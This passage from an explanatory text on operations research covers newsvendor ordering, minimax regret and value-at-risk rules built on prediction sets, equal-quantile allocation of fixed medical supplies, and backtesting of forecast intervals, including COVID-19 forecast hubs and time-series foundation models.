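An 84% interval would have led to exactly 117. Researchers customarily publish 95% intervals for reasons unrelated to the cost of oxygen. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) left decisions based on confidence sets to future research, but predicted that researchers would do better if they stopped fixing the coverage level in advance.

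The definition of a loss matters too. Suppose a shop earns 4 on each item it sells and loses 1 on each item left over. Maximising profit and minimising the cost of mismatch lead to the same order on average, but not in the worst case. The worst profit always comes from the lowest demand, so a shop that maximises its worst profit orders 61, the bottom of the interval. Chen and Xie (2020), in *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Demand and Yield Randomness*, call the worst-case criterion conservative for this kind of reason and describe **minimax regret** as a less conservative alternative. Regret is the gap between the result of an order and the result of the best order for the true distribution, and the planner chooses the order that minimises the largest possible regret. Perakis and Roels (2008), in *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Partial Information*, worked out such orders for planners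 who know only some features of demand, such as its mean or variance. If the shop knows only that demand lies between 61 and 139, minimax regret brings its order back to 123.5.

### Who should plan for the worst case

Several papers in 2025 showed that planning for the worst case in an interval, which had looked like a rough substitute for the real rule, is exactly right for a particular kind of planner. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) considers a planner who wants the best result she can count on with, say, 95% probability. This measure is called **value at risk** in finance. In the oxygen example, the loss from an order exceeds it in only one week in 20.

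Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, gives a short proof that a planner who knows the true probabilities can replace the full distribution of demand with the right set of demand levels and still achieve the lowest loss she can guarantee with 95% probability. If she takes any set that contains demand with 95% probability and chooses the order whose worst loss inside the set is smallest, her loss will be no larger than that worst loss with at least 95% probability. Conversely, for any order, the demand levels at which it loses no more than its value at risk form a set with at least 95% probability, and the worst loss inside that set is the value at risk.

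For a bell curve with these costs, the right set is the ordinary 95% interval. An order of 123.5 therefore has the lowest possible value at risk, 63, compared with 68 for an order of 117. The larger order raises the average weekly cost by 1.4 and reduces the loss in a bad week by about 5. A risk-neutral planner, who cares only about the average, should refuse this trade. Simeone shows that such a planner needs the full distribution to find the best action.

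Caution can reduce average utility more in other problems. Kiyani and his co-authors tested their method on chest X-rays, with four diagnoses, four possible actions and a utility score for each pairing. Maximising expected utility with calibrated probabilities gave the highest average utility but led to "no action" in more than 60% of COVID-19 cases. The cautious rule, using prediction sets meant to miss the true diagnosis 2% of the time, reduced that share to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. In a film-recommendation test, it reduced recommendations of disliked films by 75% and average utility by 15%. These losses depend on the utility scores, which the researchers chose themselves, with AI assistance in the medical case.

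*Certified Decisions* (2025) shows more generally that, for any decision with a guaranteed bound on its loss, optimizing for the worst case over some confidence set does at least as well. The theorem does not specify which set to use, and a poor choice can still lead to a very conservative decision.

Value at risk has a well-known blind spot, which is that it takes no account of how bad the remaining 5% of weeks are. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, keep the interval but return to average loss. They assume that the planner knows the interval's coverage and nothing else about the probabilities, and find the largest expected loss that an order could have. If the worst loss outside the interval is larger than the worst inside, it is

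worst loss inside + 5% × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

Suppose demand can never exceed 200 cylinders. With the usual costs, the best order under this formula is still 123.5. The order changes only if each cylinder short in an extreme week costs more than 19, because the planner weights those weeks at 5% and the rest at 95%. Now suppose every neighbouring hospital is also full in weeks when demand passes 139, so each missing cylinder costs 40. The order jumps to 195, because demand could be 200 in all of the 5% of weeks that are extreme. A planner with the same costs who trusted the bell curve would order about 139, so knowing the shape of the tail is very valuable in a case like this.

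For all of these guarantees, it matters which cases the 95% is averaged over. The conformal intervals that Kiyani's group used cover 95% of all cases taken together, so an action chosen in a tenth of cases could fail half the time if the others never failed. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, build sets whose coverage holds separately for each action taken. In their tests on two real datasets, this brought each action's failure rate closer to the target while keeping utility competitive. Their method handles only a finite list of actions, which suits choosing a treatment or a number of whole racks of cylinders.

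When the action changes the outcome, as it does with vaccines, each action needs its own set of likely outcomes. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, point out that 95% coverage for each set is not enough, because the planner picks the action whose set looks best, and that set may be wrong. With three possible actions, the chosen set could miss up to 15% of the time. They instead require coverage of the chosen action's outcome, and prove that the worst-case rule is then optimal for planners who care about value at risk. In simulations and an email-marketing experiment, their method gave higher utility than existing ones and kept its coverage.

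### Conditions for the newsvendor rule

The rule is exact if the planner knows both costs, each extra unit of shortage or surplus costs the same as the last, the forecast is calibrated, and she makes a single decision whose effects do not carry over to later ones. Real decisions often do not meet all of these conditions.

Surplus costs are usually easier to estimate than shortage costs, though Khanra and Soman note that the resale value of leftovers can be uncertain. They call the loss of goodwill after a shortage the most elusive cost in the model. For a hospital, the cost of moving a patient to another site is at least as hard to express in money.

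Suppose a neighbouring clinic can lend ten cylinders, so the first ten missing ones cost 4 each and every one after that costs 20. No single ratio of costs describes this problem, but the manager can still reason about one more cylinder at a time. She adds cylinders until the expected saving from the next one, averaged over small and large shortages, equals its expected rent, which happens at about 127 cylinders instead of 117. This answer depends heavily on the probability of demand above 137, a range in which she has the fewest past weeks of data.

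The overconfident forecaster who halves the standard deviation to 10 leads the manager to order 108 and expect a cost of 14, but the actual expected cost is 31. Errors in the mean can matter more. In Khanra and Soman's example with normal demand, a 10% error in the mean changed the order more than 10% errors in the standard deviation and both costs combined.

Full calibration is hard to achieve when a forecast covers many outcomes at once. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, show that a weaker condition is enough for a risk-neutral planner. This condition, **decision calibration**, requires forecasts to be right on average only within each group of cases that lead to the same action. When it holds, no policy based on the forecast has a better worst case than acting as if the forecast were true.

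The manager may also have information the model lacks, such as a nurse's report of an outbreak in a nearby care home. Hullman's group argue that the most useful forecast for such a person would combine her information with the model's.

The basic rule covers a single order and treats leftovers as a pure loss. If the manager can recover half the rent by using leftover cylinders the next week, the surplus cost falls to 0.5, the target level rises to 0.89 and the order rises to about 124. If the supplier instead offers midweek deliveries for an extra 1.5 per cylinder, a shortage costs only 1.5, the target level falls to 0.6 and the order drops to 105. When stock carries over for many weeks, planners also need a rule for when to reorder, which Arrow and his co-authors derived in their many-period model. A manager who must share the cylinders among several wards faces a different problem, because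 giving a cylinder to one ward leaves one fewer for the others.

### When people disagree about the costs

Suppose the finance office assigns a loss of 2 to each missing cylinder and the doctors assign a loss of 9. Finance would order 109 cylinders and the doctors 126. They don't have to settle this disagreement before Friday.

The manager can first use the rule in reverse to find the relative costs each proposed order implies. An order of 117 is best if a shortage is four times as bad as a surplus, and an order of 133 is best if it is 19 times as bad. People who cannot put a price on a patient transfer may still be able to judge which ratio is closer to the truth.

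She can then see how much each order would cost if the other side were right. The table shows the expected extra cost per week compared with the best order under that view.

| Order | Extra cost if a shortage costs 2 | Extra cost if a shortage costs 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 109 (finance) | 0 | 17 |
| 119 | 3 | 2 |
| 126 (doctors) | 7 | 0 |

An order of 119 is nearly as good as the best order under either view, so the dispute matters less than it seemed to. Khanra and Soman cite a 1988 paper by Lowe, Schwarz and McGavin that took this approach, minimising the extra cost when the costs are uncertain. If the manager thinks the two sides are equally likely to be right, she can average their figures, which gives a shortage cost of 5.5 and an order of about 120.

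The dispute is also a reason for forecasters to publish the whole distribution. Kiyani and Hassani's paper shows that one forecast can be decision-calibrated for many users at once, so finance and the doctors can use the same distribution while they disagree about costs. Prediction sets may not have this advantage. The best set for a cautious planner depends on her costs, and when Kiyani's group published their value-at-risk results in February 2025, they left open whether one set could serve many cautious planners with different costs. A forecaster who publishes only a 95% interval has already made part of the choice about costs, probably without realizing it.

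## Dividing a fixed supply

The oxygen manager could choose how many cylinders to order, but a regional health office in a shortage often has a **fixed supply**, a total that it cannot raise and must divide among several claimants. Suppose it has K cylinders for next week and must send them to the districts before it knows how many each will need. It aims to minimize the total expected unmet need across all districts.

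### The equal-quantile rule

As with a single order, one more cylinder reduces a district's expected unmet need by the probability that the district needs more than it already has. If this probability is 35% in one district and 7% in another, moving a cylinder from the second to the first reduces total expected unmet need by about 0.28 cylinders. The office can keep making such moves until the probability is the same everywhere. Each extra cylinder in a district is less likely to be needed than the one before, so this split minimizes total expected unmet need.

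The best split therefore gives every district the same quantile of its own forecast, at the level where the amounts add up to K. Gerding and colleagues, who built a forecast score on this rule, note that people often attribute it to Hadley and Whitin (1963). A computer can find the level by starting with a guess, then raising it if the quantiles add up to less than K or lowering it if they add up to more. The supply sets the level here, whereas the costs of shortage and surplus set it in the one-quantity problem.

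Suppose two districts each have a normal forecast of need with a mean of 100. The standard deviation is 10 in the steady district and 40 in the uncertain one. The table compares the equal-quantile split with a split in proportion to the means, which gives each district half.

| Supply | Split | Steady district | Uncertain district | Chance the next cylinder is needed (steady, uncertain) | Expected unmet need |
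| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 230 | Equal quantile | 106 | 124 | 27%, 27% | 8.4 |
| 230 | Proportional | 115 | 115 | 7%, 35% | 9.9 |
| 170 | Equal quantile | 94 | 76 | 73%, 73% | 38.4 |
| 170 | Proportional | 85 | 85 | 93%, 65% | 39.9 |

With 230 cylinders, the office can give both districts their mean need and has 30 left to divide. The steady district will rarely use more than a few of these, so most go to the uncertain one. With 170, at least one district will almost certainly run short. The steady district is nearly sure to use its first 85 cylinders, while the uncertain one may need only 60, so the office takes more of the cut from the uncertain district. With 200, each district gets 100 and the difference in uncertainty doesn't affect the split.

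Much of the unmet need is unavoidable, which makes the gain over the proportional split look small. If the two needs are independent, an office with 230 cylinders that knew both needs in advance would still leave 5.6 unmet on average. The proportional split leaves 4.2 more and the equal-quantile split 2.8 more, so the equal-quantile split removes about a third of the avoidable shortage.

Proportional splits are exactly right when the forecasts have the same shape and differ only in scale. In Gerding and colleagues' example, two places have exponential forecasts (small needs are likely and very large ones are rare) with means of 1 and 4. The best split of 5 units is 1 and 4, and the best split of 10 is 2 and 8. Real forecasts for small places are often less certain relative to their size. With means of 100 and 400 and standard deviations of 20 and 40, the best split of 560 units is 120 and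 440, while a proportional split would give the small place only 112.

The common probability also shows how much unmet need one more cylinder would prevent, which is 0.27 units when the office has 230 cylinders and 0.73 when it has 170. Gerding and colleagues point out that officials can sometimes raise K by shifting money from other measures, and this figure helps them judge whether to do so.

When supplies are very short, the standard formula can produce negative amounts. Turken, Tan and colleagues (2012), in *The Multi-product Newsvendor Problem*, credit Lau and Lau (1996) with being among the first to notice this. With only 50 cylinders, the formula would give the steady district 70 and the uncertain one minus 20. The remedy is to set the negative amount to zero and divide the supply among the remaining places, so the steady district gets all 50. A place may also get nothing if it has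 a good chance of needing nothing. If that chance is 30%, its first cylinder has a 70% chance of being useful, so it gets none as long as the next cylinder elsewhere is more likely than that to be useful.

Some resources can be allocated only in large units. *A stochastic programming approach for dynamic allocation of bed capacity* allocates beds for infectious patients by the whole room because of the risk of infection. Planners can assign rooms of equal size one at a time, each to the hospital where it most reduces expected unmet need.

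### Weights, floors and fairness

The basic rule assumes that every unmet unit does equal harm. If the harm differs, the office multiplies each district's probability of needing another cylinder by a weight and divides the supply so that the products are equal. Suppose a missing cylinder does twice as much harm in the uncertain district, perhaps because patients there live far from another hospital. With 170 cylinders, the steady district's share falls from 94 to 70 and the uncertain district's rises from 76 to 100. The change is large because, with double the weight, a cylinder that the uncertain district needs half the time counts as much as one that the steady district is almost certain to use.

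These weights cannot come from a forecast. The officials responsible for the result have to choose them, and should probably do so before they see which district each choice would favour. Leaving the weights out is also a choice, because it sets them all to one. The officials may also have to decide whether it is fair to give districts equal chances of having enough. In the short-supply example, both districts have a 27% chance of being fully covered, but the expected shortfall is about 8% of mean need in the steady district and about 31% in the uncertain one.

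The table shows what several rules would do with 170 cylinders.

| Rule | Steady district gets | Uncertain district gets | Unmet, steady | Unmet, uncertain | Unmet, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal quantile | 94 | 76 | 7.7 | 30.7 | 38.4 |
| At least 80 each | 90 | 80 | 10.8 | 27.9 | 38.7 |
| Equal expected unmet need | 79 | 91 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 41.9 |
| Double weight on the uncertain district | 70 | 100 | 30.1 | 15.9 | 46.0 |

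A floor of 80 adds only 0.3 to the total expected shortage, while making the expected shortages equal adds 3.5. With these figures, officials can decide how much extra shortage to accept for a fairer split. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) gives the method for floors when each product's floor is the stock already on the shelf. Any product whose target falls below its floor stays at the floor, and the planner lowers the common level for the others until the total fits the supply.

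Fairness rules can also fail because officials control too little of the supply. *Equalizing access to pandemic influenza vaccines through optimal allocation* studies Texas, which can use a discretionary reserve of flu vaccine to even out coverage among counties. Dividing all the doses by the number of people in the priority groups gives an ideal coverage of 64.3%. If the state can send the reserve to any county, reserving 5% of doses achieves 44.6% coverage, 15% achieves 58.4% and 25% achieves 63.2%.

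In *Designing Resource Allocation Tools to Promote Fair Allocation*, Verma, Morais and colleagues (2023) found that showing people the amount per person, rather than per community, may reduce unfair splits. They ran three online experiments, with 239, 244 and 495 participants, who divided money between two fictional aid programmes that served communities of different sizes. They counted a split as fair if every person received the same amount, which fits their setup because everyone had comparable needs.

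### Goods that change later need

The argument behind the equal-quantile rule does not hold for vaccines. A dose protects both the person who receives it and the people they might have infected, so each additional dose can become more valuable as coverage rises. When that happens, a split that makes the next dose equally valuable everywhere may be the worst one available.

*Comparative performance of between-population vaccine allocation strategies with applications for emerging pandemics* describes the resulting pattern for two populations of different sizes that do not mix. With very few doses, the best plan gives them all to the smaller population. Once that population reaches its threshold, extra doses go to the larger one. As supply grows further, the best plan at some point switches abruptly to giving every dose to the larger population. A proportional split is best only when there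 are enough doses for both populations to reach their thresholds.

Westerink-Duijzer, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2015) found that the vaccine allocations with the greatest health benefits are rarely equitable. In *Dose-Optimal Vaccine Allocation over Multiple Populations* (2018), they advise policy makers to concentrate doses on some populations, because splitting them equally among all populations would be substantially less effective.

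The switching seems to depend on the model, though. *Optimal vaccination in a stochastic epidemic model of two non-interacting populations* (2014) models outbreaks that develop randomly, starting with one infected person in each of two populations with 1,500 people in total. In that model, the best plan is to share doses roughly in proportion to population, however many doses there are.

Dividing doses equitably also reduced the benefit fairly little in a model of COVID-19 vaccination with 2 billion doses, described in *Within-country age-based prioritisation, global allocation, and public health impact of a vaccine*. Sharing doses among countries by their population aged 65 and over averted 1.25 deaths per 100 fully vaccinated people, compared with 1.43 under the best plan the researchers could find. All of these results come from models, so an office that wants to concentrate its doses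 should first check that the plan still works under different assumptions about spread.

### Delivery costs and transfers

If delivery costs differ, the office should subtract each district's cost from the value of its next cylinder. Suppose each missing cylinder costs 4 and delivery to the uncertain district costs 1 more than delivery to the steady one. With 170 cylinders, the best split becomes about 100 and 70.

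Districts may also pass cylinders to each other once they know their needs. Fafe and Goyal (2026), in *Multi-location Newsvendor*, study a seller who stocks several warehouses and can later ship between them. If shipping a unit costs the same between any two warehouses, each should still be stocked to the same quantile of its demand. Their cost formula implies that this also holds when the total supply is fixed.

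The shipping cost affects how much to buy in total. Suppose the two districts' needs are independent, a shortage costs 4 and a surplus costs 1. An office that can choose its total would buy 242 cylinders if transfers were impossible, 238 if they cost 2.5 per cylinder, and 235 if they were free. When shipping costs more between some places than others, Fafe and Goyal use an approximate rule that gives more weight to places that are cheap to reach. In their numerical experiments, the rule cut average costs by 20% to 53% compared with stocking each place separately, and its costs averaged 2% to 10% above the best solution for the same simulated demands.

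### A shared reserve

Suppose each district wants a 90% chance of having enough cylinders. The steady district needs a buffer of about 13 above its mean and the uncertain one about 51, or 64 in total. If their needs are independent, a shared reserve of only about 53 gives a 90% chance of meeting their combined need, because high need in one district often coincides with ordinary or low need in the other. The shared reserve is also more reliable, since separate buffers give only an 81% chance that both districts have enough.

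The correlation between needs affects the size of the reserve but not the equal-quantile split. Total expected unmet need is the sum of each district's expected unmet need, whether or not their bad weeks coincide, so the office can divide a supply using a separate forecast for each district. To size a reserve, it also has to know how the needs are correlated. At a correlation of 0.7, the pooled buffer rises from 53 to 61. With perfect correlation it is 64, and pooling no longer reduces the buffer.

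Eppen (1979), in *Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem*, calculated the savings from pooling stock when demand is normally distributed. If demands are identical and uncorrelated across locations, the cost of a pooled stock grows with the square root of the number of locations. Four locations that pool their stock would need half the total buffer they would need separately, and eight would need about a third.

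Extreme needs reduce this gain. Bimpikis and Markakis, in *Inventory Pooling under Heavy-Tailed Demand*, study distributions in which very large values are much more common than under a normal distribution. They fitted one to a year's sales of 626 similar sneakers, which the normal distribution fitted poorly. For that distribution, their formula implies that pooling four places would cut costs by about 32% instead of 50%. Pooling's effect on stock is less predictable than its effect on cost. *A Copula Approach to Inventory Pooling Problems with Newsvendor Products* (2012) notes that for some skewed distributions the best pooled stock is larger than the separate stocks combined.

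In a more realistic case, Huang, Araz and colleagues (2017), in *Stockpiling Ventilators for Influenza Pandemics*, worked with the Texas state health agency on how many ventilators to hold in eight regions and how many in a central store that could send them where needed. The agency chooses how much risk to accept, and the model calculates the smallest stock that stays within that limit. If the agency accepts an average of five patients going without a ventilator in a mild pandemic, that stock is 272 ventilators, with only 12 in the central store.

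One reason is that peak demand in different regions had an average correlation of about 0.7. With eight equal regions, pooling at that correlation saves 14% of the buffer, compared with about 65% if peaks were uncorrelated. The researchers also assumed that one in five ventilators sent from the central store would not be used effectively. The central share grows if either the correlation or this loss is lower. The researchers estimated the correlation from six flu seasons and the 2009 pandemic, so it is quite uncertain.

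A reserve also depends on how much its members contribute. *Mathematical optimization models for reallocating and sharing health equipment in pandemic situations* describes a model by Mehrotra and colleagues in which a central agency moves ventilators between states, but each state decides what share of its own to offer. A state that is worried about its own peak in demand may offer few, even if sharing more would greatly help the others.

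### Sending part now

An office that holds back some cylinders can send them when it knows more. The table shows the expected unmet need for the two districts, with 230 cylinders and independent needs, if a late delivery does as much good as an early one.

| Plan | Expected unmet need |
| --- | --- |
| Send all 230 now | 8.4 |
| Send all 230 after a new forecast halves the uncertain district's standard deviation | 7.1 |
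| Send 100 to each district now and 30 once needs are known | 6.4 |
| Send all 230 once needs are known | 5.6 |

Holding back only 30 cylinders gives about three-quarters of the benefit of holding back all of them. If some patients would die before a late delivery arrived, the office should keep less in reserve.

Holding back supply also helps when more serious needs tend to arrive later. Airlines face this problem when they sell cheap seats early and expensive ones late. If the fares are 100 and 250, an airline should refuse a cheap booking when the chance of selling that seat at the full fare is above 40%. The health office can apply the same reasoning when one district has mild cases today and another may have severe ones next week.

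Waiting usually costs money, and changing a plan can too. Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, simulated a shop that has three chances to order a perishable product. Extra units cost 20% to 30% more at the second chance and 40% to 60% more at the third. Cancelling a unit costs 30% to 50% of its price at the second chance and twice that at the third.

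The researchers gave the shop one of two artificial forecasters, equally accurate at every stage. The stable forecaster's errors shrank but stayed on the same side of the truth, while the unstable one's errors flipped from too high to too low and back. Over 10,000 periods with a selling price of 5, the shop earned an average of 65.0 with the stable forecasts and 63.6 with the unstable ones, which led it to pay more to reverse earlier orders. A shop that waited for the last and most accurate forecast earned 52.3 with either forecaster, because it paid the highest price for everything.

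They also tried a more cautious plan, in which the shop ordered only the median forecast at the first two chances and the most profitable quantile at the last. This raised profit slightly with the stable forecasts, to 65.4, but lowered it to 63.2 with the unstable ones. The figures depend on the invented costs and errors, but the results suggest that accuracy scores can miss forecast stability, which matters to anyone who acts in stages. For example, an office has the same kind of cost when it sends trucks on Monday and calls some back on Wednesday.

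Forecasters can reduce these swings with little loss of forecast quality. Van Belle and colleagues trained a neural network to avoid large revisions as well as errors. On daily sales of Walmart products, they could cut the average revision by 60% while making the forecasts only 0.5% worse. On a set of monthly series, the same loss of quality allowed a 26% cut. A planner who cannot retrain the model can average each new forecast with the previous one for the same date. Giving the older forecast a quarter of the weight shrank revisions to the Walmart forecasts by about 26% and lowered quality by only 0.1%.

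## Do the intervals contain what happened?

The rules for ordering and sharing assume that the forecast's quantiles are correct. If a forecaster's 0.8 quantile is really the 0.6 quantile, a manager who orders that amount will run short in 40% of weeks instead of 20%. Analysts look for such errors with a **backtest**, in which they make forecasts for past dates using only the data available at the time, then compare them with what happened.

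Suppose the oxygen manager has three years of weekly records. She fits her model to the first year, forecasts each of the next four weeks, adds one week of data and repeats until the records end. This gives her about 100 forecasts at each horizon. For each horizon, she calculates the coverage of the 80% intervals and their average width, which measures sharpness. If the weeks are independent, sound 80% intervals will usually cover between 72% and 88% of 100 outcomes, so 75% coverage is not strong evidence of a problem. Forecasts made four weeks ahead overlap, and their errors tend to come in runs, so 100 of them contain less information than 100 independent ones.

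### Scoring coverage and width together

A forecaster can always raise coverage by widening the intervals, so analysts use scores that penalise both misses and width. The **quantile score** is the pinball loss from quantile regression, applied to a forecast after the outcome is known. It adds q for each unit the outcome is above the forecast and 1 − q for each unit below, so lower is better. At q = 0.8, five times this score equals the manager's loss from ordering Q, since each missing cylinder costs her 4 and each unused one costs 1.

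The **interval score** rates a whole interval. If the interval runs from l to u and should miss a share α of outcomes, the score is its width plus a penalty for a miss:

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearer end, if y is outside)

For the manager's 80% interval, from 74 to 126, α is 0.2 and the penalty is 10 per cylinder. If demand is 110, the score is the width, 52. If demand is 130, it is 52 + 10 × 4 = 92. An overconfident forecaster with an interval from 87 to 113 would score 26 in the first case and 26 + 10 × 17 = 196 in the second. Over many weeks, with true demand at a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the averages are:

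| Standard deviation the forecaster assumes | 80% interval | Actual coverage | Average interval score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 87 to 113 | 48% | 89 |
| 20 (correct) | 74 to 126 | 80% | 70 |
| 40 | 49 to 151 | 99% | 103 |

The correct interval has the best average score. Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe.

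Most forecasters publish several quantiles, and the **weighted interval score** averages over all of them. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, show that with the usual weights it equals the average, over the published levels, of twice the quantile score. Here is the calculation for the manager's forecast when demand turns out to be 130:

| Quantile level | Forecast | Quantile score | Doubled |
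| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 74 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| 0.25 | 87 | 10.75 | 21.5 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 113 | 12.75 | 25.5 |
| 0.9 | 126 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Average | | | 19.1 |

The same 19.1 comes from a weighted average of the median's absolute error and the scores of the 50% and 80% intervals. The result is in cylinders. A forecaster who gave only a point forecast of 100 would score 30, the absolute error.

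The choice of score can change which forecast ranks higher. Bracher's group compare two forecasts of a count, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The outcome is 190. The first forecast scores better on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability assigned to the exact outcome. The second scores better on the weighted interval score, where lower is better, because its quantiles are closer to 190. The group's *Correction* (2022) gives the scores as 88.9 for the second and 105.3 for the first. If the count were hospital beds needed, a planner stocking to the 0.95 quantile would have had 128 beds with the second forecast and 118 with the first, so the second was arguably more useful.

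### What the large comparisons found

Two very large public forecasting contests tested intervals. *The M4 Competition* compared 61 methods on 100,000 series. The organisers ranked the 95% intervals by a scaled interval score and also reported how far each method's coverage was from 95%, according to their page, MOFC's *M4 competition*. That gap has no sign, so 91% and 99% coverage look the same, although only the first would leave a planner short. *The M5 uncertainty competition* asked for nine quantiles of 42,840 series of Walmart sales, 28 days ahead. Such rankings show a planner which method did best, but not whether it was good enough to use for stocking decisions.

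The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub offers more direct evidence. From April 2020 it collected weekly forecasts from many teams for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, checked 28 models that forecast weekly deaths in the 50 states, one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks. Half of the models had 95% intervals that covered less than 80% of outcomes, and three covered less than 35%. Four of the 28 show how coverage and score can disagree:

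| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals | Weighted interval score relative to baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble of all eligible models | 90% | 53% | 0.61 |
| Baseline (repeats the latest week) | 88% | 51% | 1.00 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 52% | 22% | 0.75 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 87% | 46% | 3.17 |

The USC model's 95% intervals missed almost half of the outcomes, but its score was 25% better than the baseline's because its central forecasts were good. It could have served a planner who stocks to the median forecast, but not one who stocks to the 0.975 quantile. The epiforecasts model nearly matched the baseline's coverage, but its score was three times as high, where lower is better. This suggests that some of its forecasts were extremely wide or far off.

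Case forecasts did worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, one to four weeks ahead. No team's 50% intervals covered more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic scale. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% while cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The CDC stopped posting the forecasts in December 2021, and in the last set it posted, reported cases were outside the 95% interval for most places at every horizon. Only one team reached 90% coverage at every scale, but it stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, which were the hardest to forecast.

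Deaths follow cases by some weeks, so death forecasters could use case counts as an early signal. Case forecasters had no comparable signal, which probably explains much of the difference. Hospital admissions, which matter most for beds and oxygen, were also hard to forecast. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that in 2022–23 the ensemble's 95% intervals for flu admissions covered about 86% of outcomes one week ahead and 78% four weeks ahead. *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* reports that an ensemble's 90% intervals for admissions to individual hospital trusts in England covered 76% of outcomes two weeks ahead.

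### Why intervals are too narrow, especially at turning points

Forecasters estimate their models from limited data, and the simplest interval formulas leave out the error in those estimates. If the manager estimates the mean and standard deviation from ten weeks and goes 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean, her 95% interval covers about 91% of outcomes. With 100 weeks, it covers almost 95%.

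A wrong model can reduce coverage more, especially at long horizons. If demand follows the smoothing model with α = 0.3 but the forecaster assumes the level never changes, the 95% interval for twelve weeks ahead contains only about 84% of outcomes.

Neither error accounts for coverage below 50%. The larger problem is that the process being forecast changes. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) attribute the difficulty of economic forecasting largely to such changes. If an outbreak raises the hospital's mean demand from 100 to 130 and the forecast stays the same, the interval from 61 to 139 covers 67% of outcomes, and the usual order of 117 meets demand in only about one week in four. If six weeks of the year are like this and the other 46 are normal, the interval still covers about 92% of outcomes over the year, so a manager who looked only at the annual figure would see little wrong.

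Forecasts also tend to err in a predictable direction at turning points. Cramer's group found that models forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In Florida and North Dakota, even the ensemble's 95% intervals covered less than 80% of outcomes during selected waves. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that the Australian ensemble tended to forecast too little activity at the start of a wave and too much at its peak, though the peaks still fell inside its very wide intervals. A health office that relied on such forecasts would tend to send too few resources to districts where a wave was starting and too many to districts where one was ending.

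Wider intervals are more likely to contain what happens, but planning for them costs more. In the rising and falling phases, the Hub's baseline, which always predicts no change, beat most teams' case forecasts only because its intervals were wider. A hospital that stocked enough cylinders to cover such wide intervals all year would pay for many that went unused in quiet months.

### Time-series foundation models

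Three recent studies test the calibration of these models, and at first sight they disagree.

Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five of these models against ARIMA and a neural network called N-BEATS on 419 series in six datasets, including online reviews, Walmart sales and crime reports. At each of the nine quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9, they measured the gap between the level and the share of outcomes that fell below the predicted quantile, then averaged the gaps. The foundation models' average gap was generally near or below 5 percentage points, except on a difficult series of patent counts. The foundation models were better calibrated than ARIMA and N-BEATS, whose intervals were too wide. But when models built long forecasts by feeding their own predictions back in as data, their intervals were consistently too narrow.

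*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (November 2026) reports less favourable results for 14 models on 55 dataset configurations. The best models again had average gaps of about 5 points when all forecast steps were pooled. The gaps were 40% larger on average when each step ahead was measured separately, because pooling had let intervals that were too wide at some steps cancel out intervals that were too narrow at others. The worst model, Sundial, which Adler's group had not tested, had 80% intervals that covered only 40% of outcomes.

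Meyer and colleagues report much lower errors for the smaller of their two t0 models. Across 97 forecasting tasks, its 80% intervals covered 78.4% of outcomes and its 50% intervals covered 47.8%. None of the eleven quantile levels they checked was off by more than 1.4 points.

Most of the disagreement comes from how each group averaged. TiRex, a model that appears in all three studies, is an example. In Meyer's comparison on 12 tasks, its 80% intervals covered 79.4% of outcomes, which looks almost perfect. In the November study, its average gap was 5 points with the steps pooled and 8 points with them separated. Meyer's figure averages coverage across tasks, so a task with 90% coverage and one with 70% average to 80%. The November study measures the size of the error within each dataset first, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel between datasets. A hospital has only its own series,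 so the November method is closer to the risk it faces.

Extreme quantiles need a separate check. The t0 model produces no quantile above 0.9, and its software returns the 0.9 quantile when a higher one is requested. A requested 0.99 quantile therefore covered only 89.3% of outcomes. With this substitution, the manager would order 126 cylinders under her usual bell curve instead of the 147 she wanted. Meyer's group extended the model's tails with a simple exponential curve, which raised coverage to 98.4%. Chronos-2, which its developers trained on extreme quantiles, also reached 98.4% on the 12 tasks, but its 80% intervals covered only 74.4% of outcomes.

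### Correct on average, wrong for one district

**Average coverage** counts all forecasts together. **Conditional coverage** counts only those in a particular group, such as one region, product or season, or the weeks with the highest forecasts. Allocation depends on conditional coverage because the planner has to compare groups.

The two districts in the sharing problem each have a mean need of 100 cylinders, with standard deviations of 10 and 40. If an analyst pools the past errors from both to build one 80% interval, as a careless user of conformal prediction might, the interval for each district runs from 66 to 134.

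| | Steady district | Uncertain district |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage of the pooled 80% interval | almost 100% | 60% |
| Correct 80% interval | 87 to 113 | 49 to 151 |

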